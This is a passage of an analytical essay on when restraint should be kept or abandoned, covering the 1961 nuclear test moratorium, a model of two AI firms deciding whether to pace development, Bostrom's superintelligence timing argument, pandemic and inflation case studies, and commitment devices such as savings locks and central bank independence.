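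The moratorium might not have lasted much longer anyway. On 8 August, three weeks before the Soviet announcement, Kennedy told his advisers that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. One adviser suggested waiting until 1962 because of a coming debate at the United Nations. Kennedy had no proof of whether the Soviets were testing secretly, and those who wanted to resume for other reasons could point to that uncertainty, so rivalry and domestic pressure reinforced each other.

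On the Soviet side, the evidence of domestic pressure comes mostly from Khrushchev himself. He told an American envoy that his military was pressing him, and later wrote that scientists had too. But he had reasons to share the blame, and at the Kremlin meeting he himself overruled a scientist. Wellerstein thinks the real trigger was the Berlin crisis, in which Khrushchev wanted to look tough. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) gives weight to both Berlin and the Soviet military's demands. It also suggests that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

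A deeper reason is that the two countries had different incentives. Kennedy had asked a panel of scientists how testing would affect each side's weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, the United States would keep some of its lead for a while if neither country tested. If only the Soviet Union tested, in secret, it could take the lead in as little as three to four years. If both tested, they would soon reach about the same level. The United States therefore had good reason to continue the moratorium as long as it could trust the Soviet Union. But on weapons alone, the Soviet Union was better off if both countries tested than if neither did. A Soviet negotiator later said his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Inspections would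 have removed the American fear of cheating, but they would not have given the Soviet Union a reason to accept being behind.

The treaty that the three countries signed on 5 August 1963 dealt with both problems by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed tests underground. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Khrushchev accepted the narrower ban because it avoided inspections. The Soviet Union could keep working to catch up, and the Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition once the White House promised to continue underground testing. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

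### A model of two AI firms

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh asked when two AI firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a yearly chance, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow the further that firm is above the threshold. There is no risk at or below the threshold, so two firms at the threshold can stay safe by pacing, or advancing at speed g.

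A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, equal progress benefits both firms. Each firm's profits grow at α − β a year if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace.

A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A constant hazard h has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because each year might be the last. With a discount rate of r, the two futures are therefore worth

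both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

both race: 1/(r + h − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when the number under its line is no larger than the one for racing. Cancelling r and rearranging gives

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing. Pacing is worthwhile if h, the yearly chance of losing everything, is at least that large. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

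In this example, α is 40% a year, β is 30%, the discount rate is 15% and safety advances at half of full speed. Racing adds 5 percentage points to each firm's growth, so the first cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year. The table gives the value of each future in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year if both race | Both pace | Both race | Which can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
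| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Either |
| 25% | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

At 10%, both firms prefer pacing, but they may race anyway, as in a stag hunt. A firm that is slightly ahead can hold the frontier at the threshold only until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows, the leader gives up its advantage for a short period of safety and then has to race after all. The leader loses (1 − g)α, or 20 percentage points of growth, by slowing down, because the rival's progress reduces its profits either way. Above that second cutoff, a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival always races, so it no longer makes sense for both to race all the time.

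The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of risks in which restraint depends on each firm trusting the other to hold back. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, they would fall to 2% and 8%, and a hazard of 10% would be enough to rule out constant racing.

At a 2% annual risk of disaster, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both hold back, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Like the Soviet Union, which gained more from mutual testing than from mutual restraint, they would not want even a perfectly verified agreement. Yet over ten years, the chance of disaster reaches 18%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and everyone else might lose far more. A government would have the strongest case for intervening here, where the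 firms have no wish to slow down.

Firms already well past the threshold may also refuse to stop. They would have to pause while safety caught up, and they would still be at risk during the wait. In an example with two equal firms and a hazard of 10%, they would pause only if the wait was shorter than about three and a quarter years. If it was longer, they would do better by racing, even though both would have preferred never to pass the threshold.

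### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the basic model, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which progress becomes visible, profitable and risky only when a firm deploys it, a fixed time after developing it. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival finds out only when the new models appear, and then takes the same time to deploy its response. During that time, the first firm's products advance at full speed while the rival's still advance at the restrained pace.

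With a hazard of 10%, the cheating firm's profits grow by 25% a year during the lag (40% from its own progress, less 15% from its rival's). This growth offsets the 15% discount and the 10% hazard, so each year of lag is worth one year of current profit. Afterwards both firms race, which is worth another 6.7 years of current profit. Pacing is worth 10, so cheating is worth more if the lag is longer than about 3.3 years (40 months). With a hazard of 6%, pacing is still worth more than racing when everything is visible, but cheating is worth more than pacing if the lag is longer than about eight months.

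Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, observe their internal work. The same reasoning helps explain why countries found it easier to agree to ban atmospheric nuclear tests than underground ones. A country that tested a bomb in the open air could expect its rivals to know almost at once.

### Limits of the model

The model assumes that a firm can return to full speed immediately after slowing down. Kennedy argued that weapons laboratories could not do this, and the United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did. If AI companies lost staff or computing capacity during a pause, they would respond more slowly to a rival that cheated, which would increase the advantage of cheating, just as a longer lag does.

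There are also only two firms. A third firm outside the arrangement might matter as little as France did in 1961 if it was far behind. If it was close to the frontier, it could push capability above the threshold by itself, and the other two would have less reason to hold back.

In the model, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. In reality, a firm that paused might move its researchers to safety work, which would shorten the wait and make pacing more attractive. But some safety research needs access to the most capable models, so a pause could also slow it down.

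Finally, both hypothetical firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass, but real companies disagree about both. If one firm believed the hazard was 2% a year and the other believed it was 10%, the first would expect to gain by racing no matter what the second promised to do.

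## When stopping early was the right decision

Some people are right to drop a cautious strategy, because its benefits no longer justify the sacrifice. The best case for stopping is based on what another month of restraint would achieve. That month may allow growth, as when young cod reach breeding age, or provide information or time to prepare for the day the restraint ends. If these benefits don't justify the month's sacrifice, and later months look no better, the restraint should end, even if starting it was wise and its planned end is years away.

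### What waiting buys

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting for information in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government can dam a valley. The dam would bring in 40, including 10 from the first year's electricity, but it would permanently destroy a plant that grows only there. The plant has a 30% chance of yielding a medicine worth 100, and botanists could find out within a year whether it does.

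| Plan | Plant is worthless (70%) | Plant is worth 100 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study the plant for a year, then decide | 30 | 0 | 21 |

Building the dam now is better than never building it, but waiting a year is better than either, because the government keeps a choice that building the dam would eliminate. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value."

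The same figures show when to stop waiting. Once the botanists have reported, another year's delay costs 10 and provides no new information. If the government announces a year's delay but never hires the botanists, the plan is worth 0 on average, whereas building at once would have been worth 10.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one unit a year, which sells for $200. Next year the price will change permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773.

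Option value can also be a reason to keep going. Dixit and Pindyck point out that a company may sensibly run a mine at a loss for a while if reopening it would be expensive. Similarly, a government should be slower to lift a restraint that it could not easily reimpose. After the Soviet Union broke the nuclear test moratorium, Kennedy promised never to offer another one without inspections. A city that reopens its theatres too soon, by contrast, can close them again within days.

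### Carrying on because of what it has already cost

People also make the opposite mistake and persist with a failing plan because they have already spent so much on it. Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer described an experiment in which randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre got a discount. Everyone held the same ticket, and nobody could get the money back. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about four plays on average, and people with a discount went to about three.

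"We have come too far to stop now" is therefore a good argument if it means that the strategy needs little more money, time or effort, but not if it means only that a lot has already gone into it. A useful test is whether a successor who inherited the strategy today, and would get neither credit nor blame for its past, would continue it.

Early judgement can prolong a bad strategy as well as end a sound one, because leaders are blamed for failure, and a leader who drops a policy after defending it for years is admitting that it failed.

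### China's exit from zero-COVID

From 2020 until December 2022, China's government tried to stamp out every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. It officially recorded just over 5,000 deaths in that time. The policy became much more burdensome in 2022, when the Omicron variant spread too easily for these methods to contain. That spring, the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months.

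The best use of the time gained by the restrictions was to vaccinate old people, who were by far the most likely to die. The danger of not doing so was clear from Hong Kong, where most people over 80 were unvaccinated when Omicron broke through in early 2022, and about 9,000 residents died within a few months. Data from the same outbreak showed that three doses of the main vaccine used in mainland China protected older people very well.

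By late November 2022, only about 40% of mainland Chinese over 80 had received a third dose of a COVID vaccine, and about one in three had not completed the first two. The campaign had begun with working-age adults, and many families feared side effects. The zero-COVID policy also made vaccination seem less urgent, since hardly anyone was catching the virus.

On 29 November, after protests in several cities, the government announced a new drive to vaccinate the over-80s. Eight days later, it dropped most of the restrictions. The virus was already escaping control in some places, so the government may have had little choice about the timing. Most of the population caught it within weeks. Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals by 12 January. Hong Xiao and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in December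 and January, with a range of 0.7 million to 4.4 million. They extrapolated from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches.

New Zealand also kept the virus out at first, but it used the time better. It gave up its elimination strategy in October 2021 but kept many restrictions until about 90% of people aged 12 or over had received two vaccine doses. Its total deaths from 2020 to 2022 were close to the number expected from earlier years.

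China's delay saved lives in 2020 and 2021, when vaccines were new or did not exist. But in December 2022 a critic could reasonably have said both that the policy had lasted too long and that it was ending too soon. Most of that year's restrictions did little to prepare the country. Three more months would have helped a great deal if the government had used them to vaccinate the old, and much less if it had carried on as before.

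### Bostrom's case that delay costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for warning that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people will also die if it is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

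His calculation counts only people alive now, who have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live about 1,400 more years on average. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching lengthens the average life whenever the chance of failure is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the chance of failure would have to be below one third.

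A more useful version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as

rP + m₁ > m₀(1 − P)

P is the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1 in 40) before a launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. The left side is the gain from a year's delay, which consists of a safer launch and a year of ordinary life (1/1,400 of the life at stake). The right side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded.

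Suppose the risk is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. The left side is about 2.2% and the right side is 2.0%, so it is worth waiting. After eight months, the risk is below 19% and the two sides are equal, so further delay loses more than it gains. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below, and the last column follows from the inequality.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
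|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A short wait is enough if research is fast, but if research is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is the better choice under these assumptions, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

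That last result depends heavily on its assumptions. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best wait at a risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls back to zero. Where research halves the risk every year, the best wait stays between three and four years under the same changes. The conclusions are therefore most reliable for fast research, but nobody knows how fast research will be.

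Bostrom expects research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, about 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when progress slows. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the system, then pause briefly before releasing it fully.

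He also considers developers who do not know how risky their system is but can test it. They do better with a rule for responding to the results than with a fixed date. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, with faster research in the middle years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, because developers can release a system that keeps passing its tests. This is a strong argument for an exit criterion based on evidence, provided that the people in charge will act on the results.

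Bostrom warns that a badly timed pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A pause might also never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because each time a launch date arrives they think "not today". Present bias usually weakens restraint, but here it would prolong the pause, because launching is the frightening step.

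In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's argument leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reply to a similar criticism was that counting only existing people is one part of a fuller moral view and worth examining by itself.

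The objection about future generations matters because the case for a short pause depends largely on whose lives count. If the goal is humanity's survival, ordinary deaths during the wait are no longer a reason to hurry, because other people will be born. The only reason to hurry is the danger that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that this danger is 0.1% a year. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months, by which time the launch risk is about 1%. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper reached a similar conclusion, that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

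### Why the famous cases favour holding on

Most well-known stories about abandoned caution end badly. The Romans stopped avoiding battle and lost an army at Cannae, and the Federal Reserve eased policy repeatedly in the 1970s while inflation climbed. When a government drops a useless restriction, nothing dramatic follows and few people write about it.

This selection bias can be large. Suppose leaders abandoned 100 cautious strategies early, 60 of them rightly and 40 wrongly. If historians retell half of the mistakes and one in 20 of the sound decisions, readers will see 20 mistakes and 3 sound decisions. They will conclude that abandoning caution is wrong 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

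One remedy is to choose a definition in advance and study every case that fits it, whatever the outcome. Researchers have done this for influenza in American cities and inflation around the world.

### American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 550,000 people in the United States. Cities closed schools, churches and theatres and banned public gatherings, then lifted the measures at different times. Three studies published in 2007 compared the results. In the largest, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, Markel, Lipman and colleagues collected weekly deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 43 cities, along with the dates of each city's measures. Thirty-four cities had school closures and gathering bans in force together, typically for four weeks and never for more than ten. Hatchett,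 Mecher and Lipsitch, in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, likewise found that few cities kept their measures for longer than six weeks.

Many cities then had a second wave. Markel and colleagues name 18 with two peaks in deaths, and they found no city whose second peak came while its first set of measures was still in force. Fourteen cities closed their schools twice, and Kansas City closed them three times. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* describes the same pattern in Sydney. Officials lifted most restrictions on 1 March 1919 because the threat seemed to have passed. Infections then grew exponentially, 20 people died on the weekend of 22–23 March, and officials reimposed the restrictions.

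This is good evidence that the measures had been holding the virus back, because each city is compared with itself, and its wealth, housing and age structure could not have changed much in a few weeks.

But the 18 cities with two peaks lost fewer people on average than the other 25, about 443 per 100,000 compared with about 551. St Louis, which had two peaks, lost 358 per 100,000, while Boston, which is not listed as having two, lost 710. CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* gives a likely reason. Hatchett's team found that cities that held down the first wave were at greater risk of a large second one. They had more people left to infect. Some cities could reopen safely mainly because the virus had already infected so many of their residents.

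It is fairer to compare a city's death toll with the toll it would have had if it had kept its measures, which only a model can estimate. Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) built such a model in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*. Scientific American reports that they studied 23 cities and estimated that measures in the 16 with the best records prevented 10–30% of deaths. San Francisco did best, and its deaths would have been 25% higher without its measures, according to Infection Control Today. By the model's estimate, the city could have avoided more than 90% of its deaths by keeping its controls continuously from September 1918 to May 1919.

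San Francisco would have needed to keep its measures in force for about 270 days, which was a lot to ask. None of the 43 cities had any in force for more than 170 days in the period that Markel's team studied. With no effective vaccine on the way, officials could have given residents only one reason to wait, which was that the virus might burn itself out elsewhere. Officials who reopened a city after six weeks may have made a reasonable decision given what they knew, even if it was wrong according to the model.

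Markel's team also found that cities with more days of measures tended to have fewer deaths. The count adds together every period in which measures were in force, so a city that stopped too soon and had to start again can have as many days as one that never stopped. The finding is therefore not direct evidence that persistence saved lives. Kansas City had the most days of all and lost 580 people per 100,000. Denver closed down twice, for a total of 151 days, and lost 631 per 100,000.

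Other differences between cities also make the comparison harder. Bootsma and Ferguson found that cities with high death rates in 1917, before the pandemic, tended to have more excess deaths in 1918, so some cities may have been less healthy to begin with. Markel's team found that population size, density, age and sex did not explain the differences, but the team could not explain every city's result. St Paul acted 35 days after its death rate began to accelerate and kept its measures for only 28 days, yet it lost fewer people than most cities.

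In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), Robert Barro reanalysed the data and agreed that the measures lowered the peak of the epidemic, but he found only a small and statistically insignificant effect on total deaths. He suggested that the measures may not have lasted long enough, since each type was in force for only about a month on average. If so, cities that stopped after a month went through the closures for little more than a delay. But he would have found the same result if the measures could never have prevented many deaths, in which case stopping early was right. The data on total deaths can't be used to tell which explanation is true, because no city kept the measures in place long enough.

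### One hundred inflation shocks

*One Hundred Inflation Shocks* (Ari, Mulas-Granados and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) makes a similar comparison for inflation. The study, by economists at the International Monetary Fund, examines 111 episodes in 56 countries between 1973 and 2014. An episode begins when inflation rises by at least two percentage points within a year, and it counts as resolved if, five years later, inflation is no more than one point above its rate before the rise.

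Countries resolved 64 of the 111 episodes, or 58%, and took more than three years on average to do so. They did worse after the oil crises of the 1970s, resolving 29 of 61. In 42 of the 47 unresolved episodes, inflation fell noticeably within three years and then stopped falling or rose again. Ari and colleagues call these cases "premature celebrations".

The phrase suggests that central banks eased too soon after inflation fell. Ari and colleagues mention that as one possible cause, but they did not count how often it happened. Inflation can also dip without any change in policy, for example when oil prices drop back while other prices keep rising. A first fall is a poor warning sign because inflation also fell in every resolved episode.

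They do compare how tight policy was after the oil crises. In countries that resolved their inflation, short-term interest rates minus inflation rose by about one percentage point compared with the years before the shock. In the other countries, the same measure fell by about 4.5 points. Part of this large difference arises because the measure subtracts inflation. Suppose two central banks both set a rate of 10%. If inflation falls to 5% in one country and stays at 12% in the other, the first bank's rate after inflation is 5% and the second's is −2%, although both made the same decision. An economist could fairly reply that the second bank should have raised its rate further, but the lower figure doesn't show that the bank abandoned its policy.

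Money supply growth avoids this problem. It slowed by about 4 points in the countries that succeeded and sped up by about 3 in those that failed, but that gap could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that money growth fluctuated much more in the countries that failed, as it would if they had stopped and started. Speder and Vonnák (2023), in *Inflation Shocks and Disinflation*, also found that interest rates rose more sharply in countries that brought high inflation down quickly.

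In the IMF study, when the first jump in inflation was below ten points, the countries that succeeded had somewhat weaker growth in the first two years than those that failed. After the oil crises, their growth over five years was no worse. If tight policy caused both results, a government that gave up early gained a little growth at first, but later had higher inflation and no lasting gain in growth.

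But the countries that failed had faced larger initial shocks. Inflation rose by an average of 9.6 points in the unresolved episodes and 4.0 points in the resolved ones. Ari and colleagues found that their main results held without the largest shocks, but they can't rule out every other difference between the countries, and they describe their findings as associations. A weak government might pressure its central bank to cut interest rates and also give in to large wage demands, so that inflation would have returned even if the bank had refused. To isolate the effect of stopping early, researchers would need countries where inflation had fallen equally far and where some central banks then eased policy for reasons unrelated to the economy.

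## Whether commitment devices hold, and how rigid they should be

A government that expects to be tempted to stop too soon can try to make stopping difficult. The usual analogy is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew knew whether to trust the Ulysses who gave those instructions or the one who later asked to be released.

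Bystanders often find it easy to decide whether to heed someone who begs to be let off. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what is coming and begs them to stop. Hardly anyone watching thinks they should, and Ahab later bears them no grudge. It is harder to know what to do when a friend makes you promise to frustrate him later and then releases you from the promise. Schelling admits that he is not neutral about such cases. He writes about oversleeping only when he is awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". A cabinet planning a five-year moratorium has the same bias, because the ministers who will have to defend it in the fourth year may have no part in the decision.

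People also bind themselves to influence others. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller has to believe him. But the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. The commitment is stronger when whoever can cancel the bet is harder to find and persuade, and Schelling notes that betting with many people would make that much harder.

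The political theorist Jon Elster once came close to treating constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, as Ulysses did at the mast, but he largely withdraws the idea in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he notes that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. He also came to doubt that constitutions bind very tightly, because the people bound by one can amend or ignore it. A drinker can give his car keys to a friend, but a society has no outsider to enforce its commitments except a few international bodies, and even they can only make a change of course harder.

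### Savers and smokers who bound themselves

Researchers have tested commitment devices on individuals in three field experiments on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 randomly chosen bank customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or balance they chose. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction, and 202 people opened one. After a year, savings in the group offered the account, including people who declined it, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group. The difference was about 81% of the group's starting savings, although the estimate is imprecise.

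The accounts restricted withdrawals but did not require deposits, and half of the new accounts never received another deposit after the opening 100 pesos. When 110 accounts passed their chosen date, all but one of their owners left the money in. The bank would release savings early if the customer could document a hospital bill, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but nobody did this in the first six months.

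Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) used a harsher device. They offered 781 smokers a savings account that allowed deposits but no withdrawals for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 83 people signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos each on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. In a surprise test after a year, smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which about 9–15% passed.

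The contract itself may explain only part of the gap. In the largest wave of the experiment, the gap after a year was 5 percentage points among those tested. About one in eight of the tested smokers who had been offered the contract had signed it, and 24% of those signers passed. Even if the contract caused all of these successes, it would explain only about 3 of the 5 points. The rest must have come from chance or from some effect of the offer on people who turned it down.

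*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports the third experiment, which involved 913 people on low incomes. Half were offered an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly payments and a penalty, chosen by the saver, for missing them. A quarter were offered a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. By the savers' goal dates, about 130 days later on average, offering the fixed-payment account had raised savings by 429 pesos, and offering the locked account had raised them by 148. But most people who signed up for the fixed payments broke the agreement.

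| Device | Share of people offered it who accepted | What they had to do | Share of signers who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account with a target balance | 28% (all locked accounts) | Reach the target | 10% within a year |
| Smoking deposit | 11% | Pass a nicotine test after six months | 34% |
| Fixed payments with a penalty | 27% | Complete the savings plan | 45% |

Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of the broken savings plans, because more than half of the defaulters stopped immediately after opening the account. John suspects that they chose penalties too small to influence them. They paid 150 to 300 pesos, around a day's wage. People who seemed to understand their own impatience were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. In other studies, too, it is common for fewer than half of the people who adopt a commitment device to follow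 through. John mentions one exception, in which the stakes were large and people could set themselves modest targets.

A broken commitment does not always harm the person who made it. Some of the smokers who failed the test said they had spent less on cigarettes. But a saver who pays a penalty and saves nothing is worse off than one who never signed.

### Rules that a legislature can rewrite

The savers in Mindanao could not change the bank's terms, but a parliament that commits itself by law can undo that commitment by passing another law.

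In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set falling limits for the federal deficit until it reached zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit above the limit, automatic cuts would fall on every programme that the law did not exempt. In 1987, after the Supreme Court had struck down the original trigger for the cuts, Congress repaired it but postponed the balanced budget to 1993. The deficit in 1990 was $221 billion, against a limit of $36 billion in the first law and $100 billion in the second. Congress abandoned the targets rather than let automatic cuts take about a third from the exposed programmes the following year.

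The law applied to forecast deficits rather than actual ones, so officials could comply by assuming faster growth or by moving a military payday into another budget year. It also limited the deficit itself, which Congress only partly controls, because a recession raises it even if nobody votes for more spending. The replacement, in 1990, limited the amounts that Congress approves each year and required it to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. Those rules worked fairly well until the budget reached a surplus in 1998, helped by a strong economy. Congress then relied heavily on an exception for emergencies, applying it even to the 2000 census, which the Constitution requires every ten years.

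In 1997 Congress adopted a formula under which Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, would pay doctors less per service whenever total spending on their services exceeded a target. Fees fell by about 5% in 2002. Doctors protested, and from 2003 Congress passed 17 laws to postpone further cuts. Because the formula was designed to recover past overspending, each postponement made the next cut larger. When Congress repealed the formula in 2015, a 21% cut was due that spring. The formula had given individual doctors no reason to economise, since one doctor's restraint hardly affected the total. It was still of some use, because Congress usually covered the cost of the postponements with savings elsewhere.

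Chile's pension system had a much better record until 2020. From 1981, most employees had to put 10% of their wages into personal accounts that they could not touch until retirement. In July 2020, with much of the country in lockdown and government aid arriving slowly, Congress let everyone withdraw up to 10% of their savings, or all of it if their account was small. It allowed a second withdrawal in December and a third the following April, then narrowly rejected a fourth at the end of 2021. Chileans withdrew about $50 billion in total, which left at least two million of them with empty accounts.

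The first withdrawal responded to a real emergency, but it was also open to people who had not lost any income, and it made the next withdrawal easier to demand. Members of Congress needed a three-fifths majority to change the constitution to allow withdrawals, and they got it because the savers the restriction was meant to protect wanted their money. Allowing withdrawals only for people in hardship might have relieved some of the pressure. Australia already allowed hardship withdrawals and still opened its pension accounts to many more people in 2020, but it closed that scheme in December as planned.

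### Handing the decision to someone else

In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed instead giving the decision to someone with different priorities. For monetary policy, that means a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The earlier example, in which a point of surprise inflation is worth 2 in calm years and 6 in equally common emergencies, shows how much stronger the banker's dislike should be.

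| How much weight the banker gives to inflation | Inflation in calm years | Inflation in emergencies | Average yearly loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the public | 2% | 6% | 6 |
| Twice as much | 1% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Five times as much | 0.4% | 1.2% | −0.4 |
| Cares about nothing else | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The public does best with a central banker five times as strict as itself. It does slightly worse with an absolutist, because an absolutist gives no help in an emergency. Rogoff's own model concerned supply shocks, but it also implies that the ideal banker is strict without being an absolutist.

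In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation since the 1950s, with no loss of growth or jobs. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence and low inflation might have the same cause, a financial industry strong enough to insist on low inflation. In poorer countries, legal independence has predicted inflation poorly, and how often governments replace the central bank governor has predicted it better. Turkey's central bank was legally independent when President Erdoğan removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation then rose from about 16% to more than 85% in October 2022, as the bank cut interest rates.

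The US Federal Reserve has recently faced its hardest test in decades. President Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates and insulting the chairman, Jerome Powell. In August he announced he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Fed board member, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The law allows a president to remove board members only "for cause", and the courts kept her in office while they considered the case. In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department had threatened to indict him over his testimony about the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. He called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates.

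The Fed did cut rates three times in late 2025 as the labour market weakened, but at the end of January its main rate was still 3.5–3.75%, well above the 1% or so that Trump had asked for. So the arrangement held through a year of pressure. But Powell's term as chairman was due to end that May, and Trump had already chosen Kevin Warsh, a former board member, to replace him.

Financial markets gave the Fed some protection that doctors' fees and Chilean pensions never had. When Trump attacked Powell in April 2025, share prices and the dollar fell sharply, and the next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Investors were also worried about tariffs, but an attack on the Fed can plainly cause market losses within hours. Postponing a cut to doctors' fees brought immediate relief to an organised group and no comparable penalty. The medical formula also forced Congress to choose, on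 a known date, between angering doctors and passing another postponement, whereas a central bank doesn't need legislators to approve each decision.

Whether a commitment device holds seems to depend more on who makes the decision and what immediate consequences politicians face for interfering than on how firmly the law is worded. Burns and Volcker led the Fed under much the same law, with very different results.

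### How expensive an exception should be

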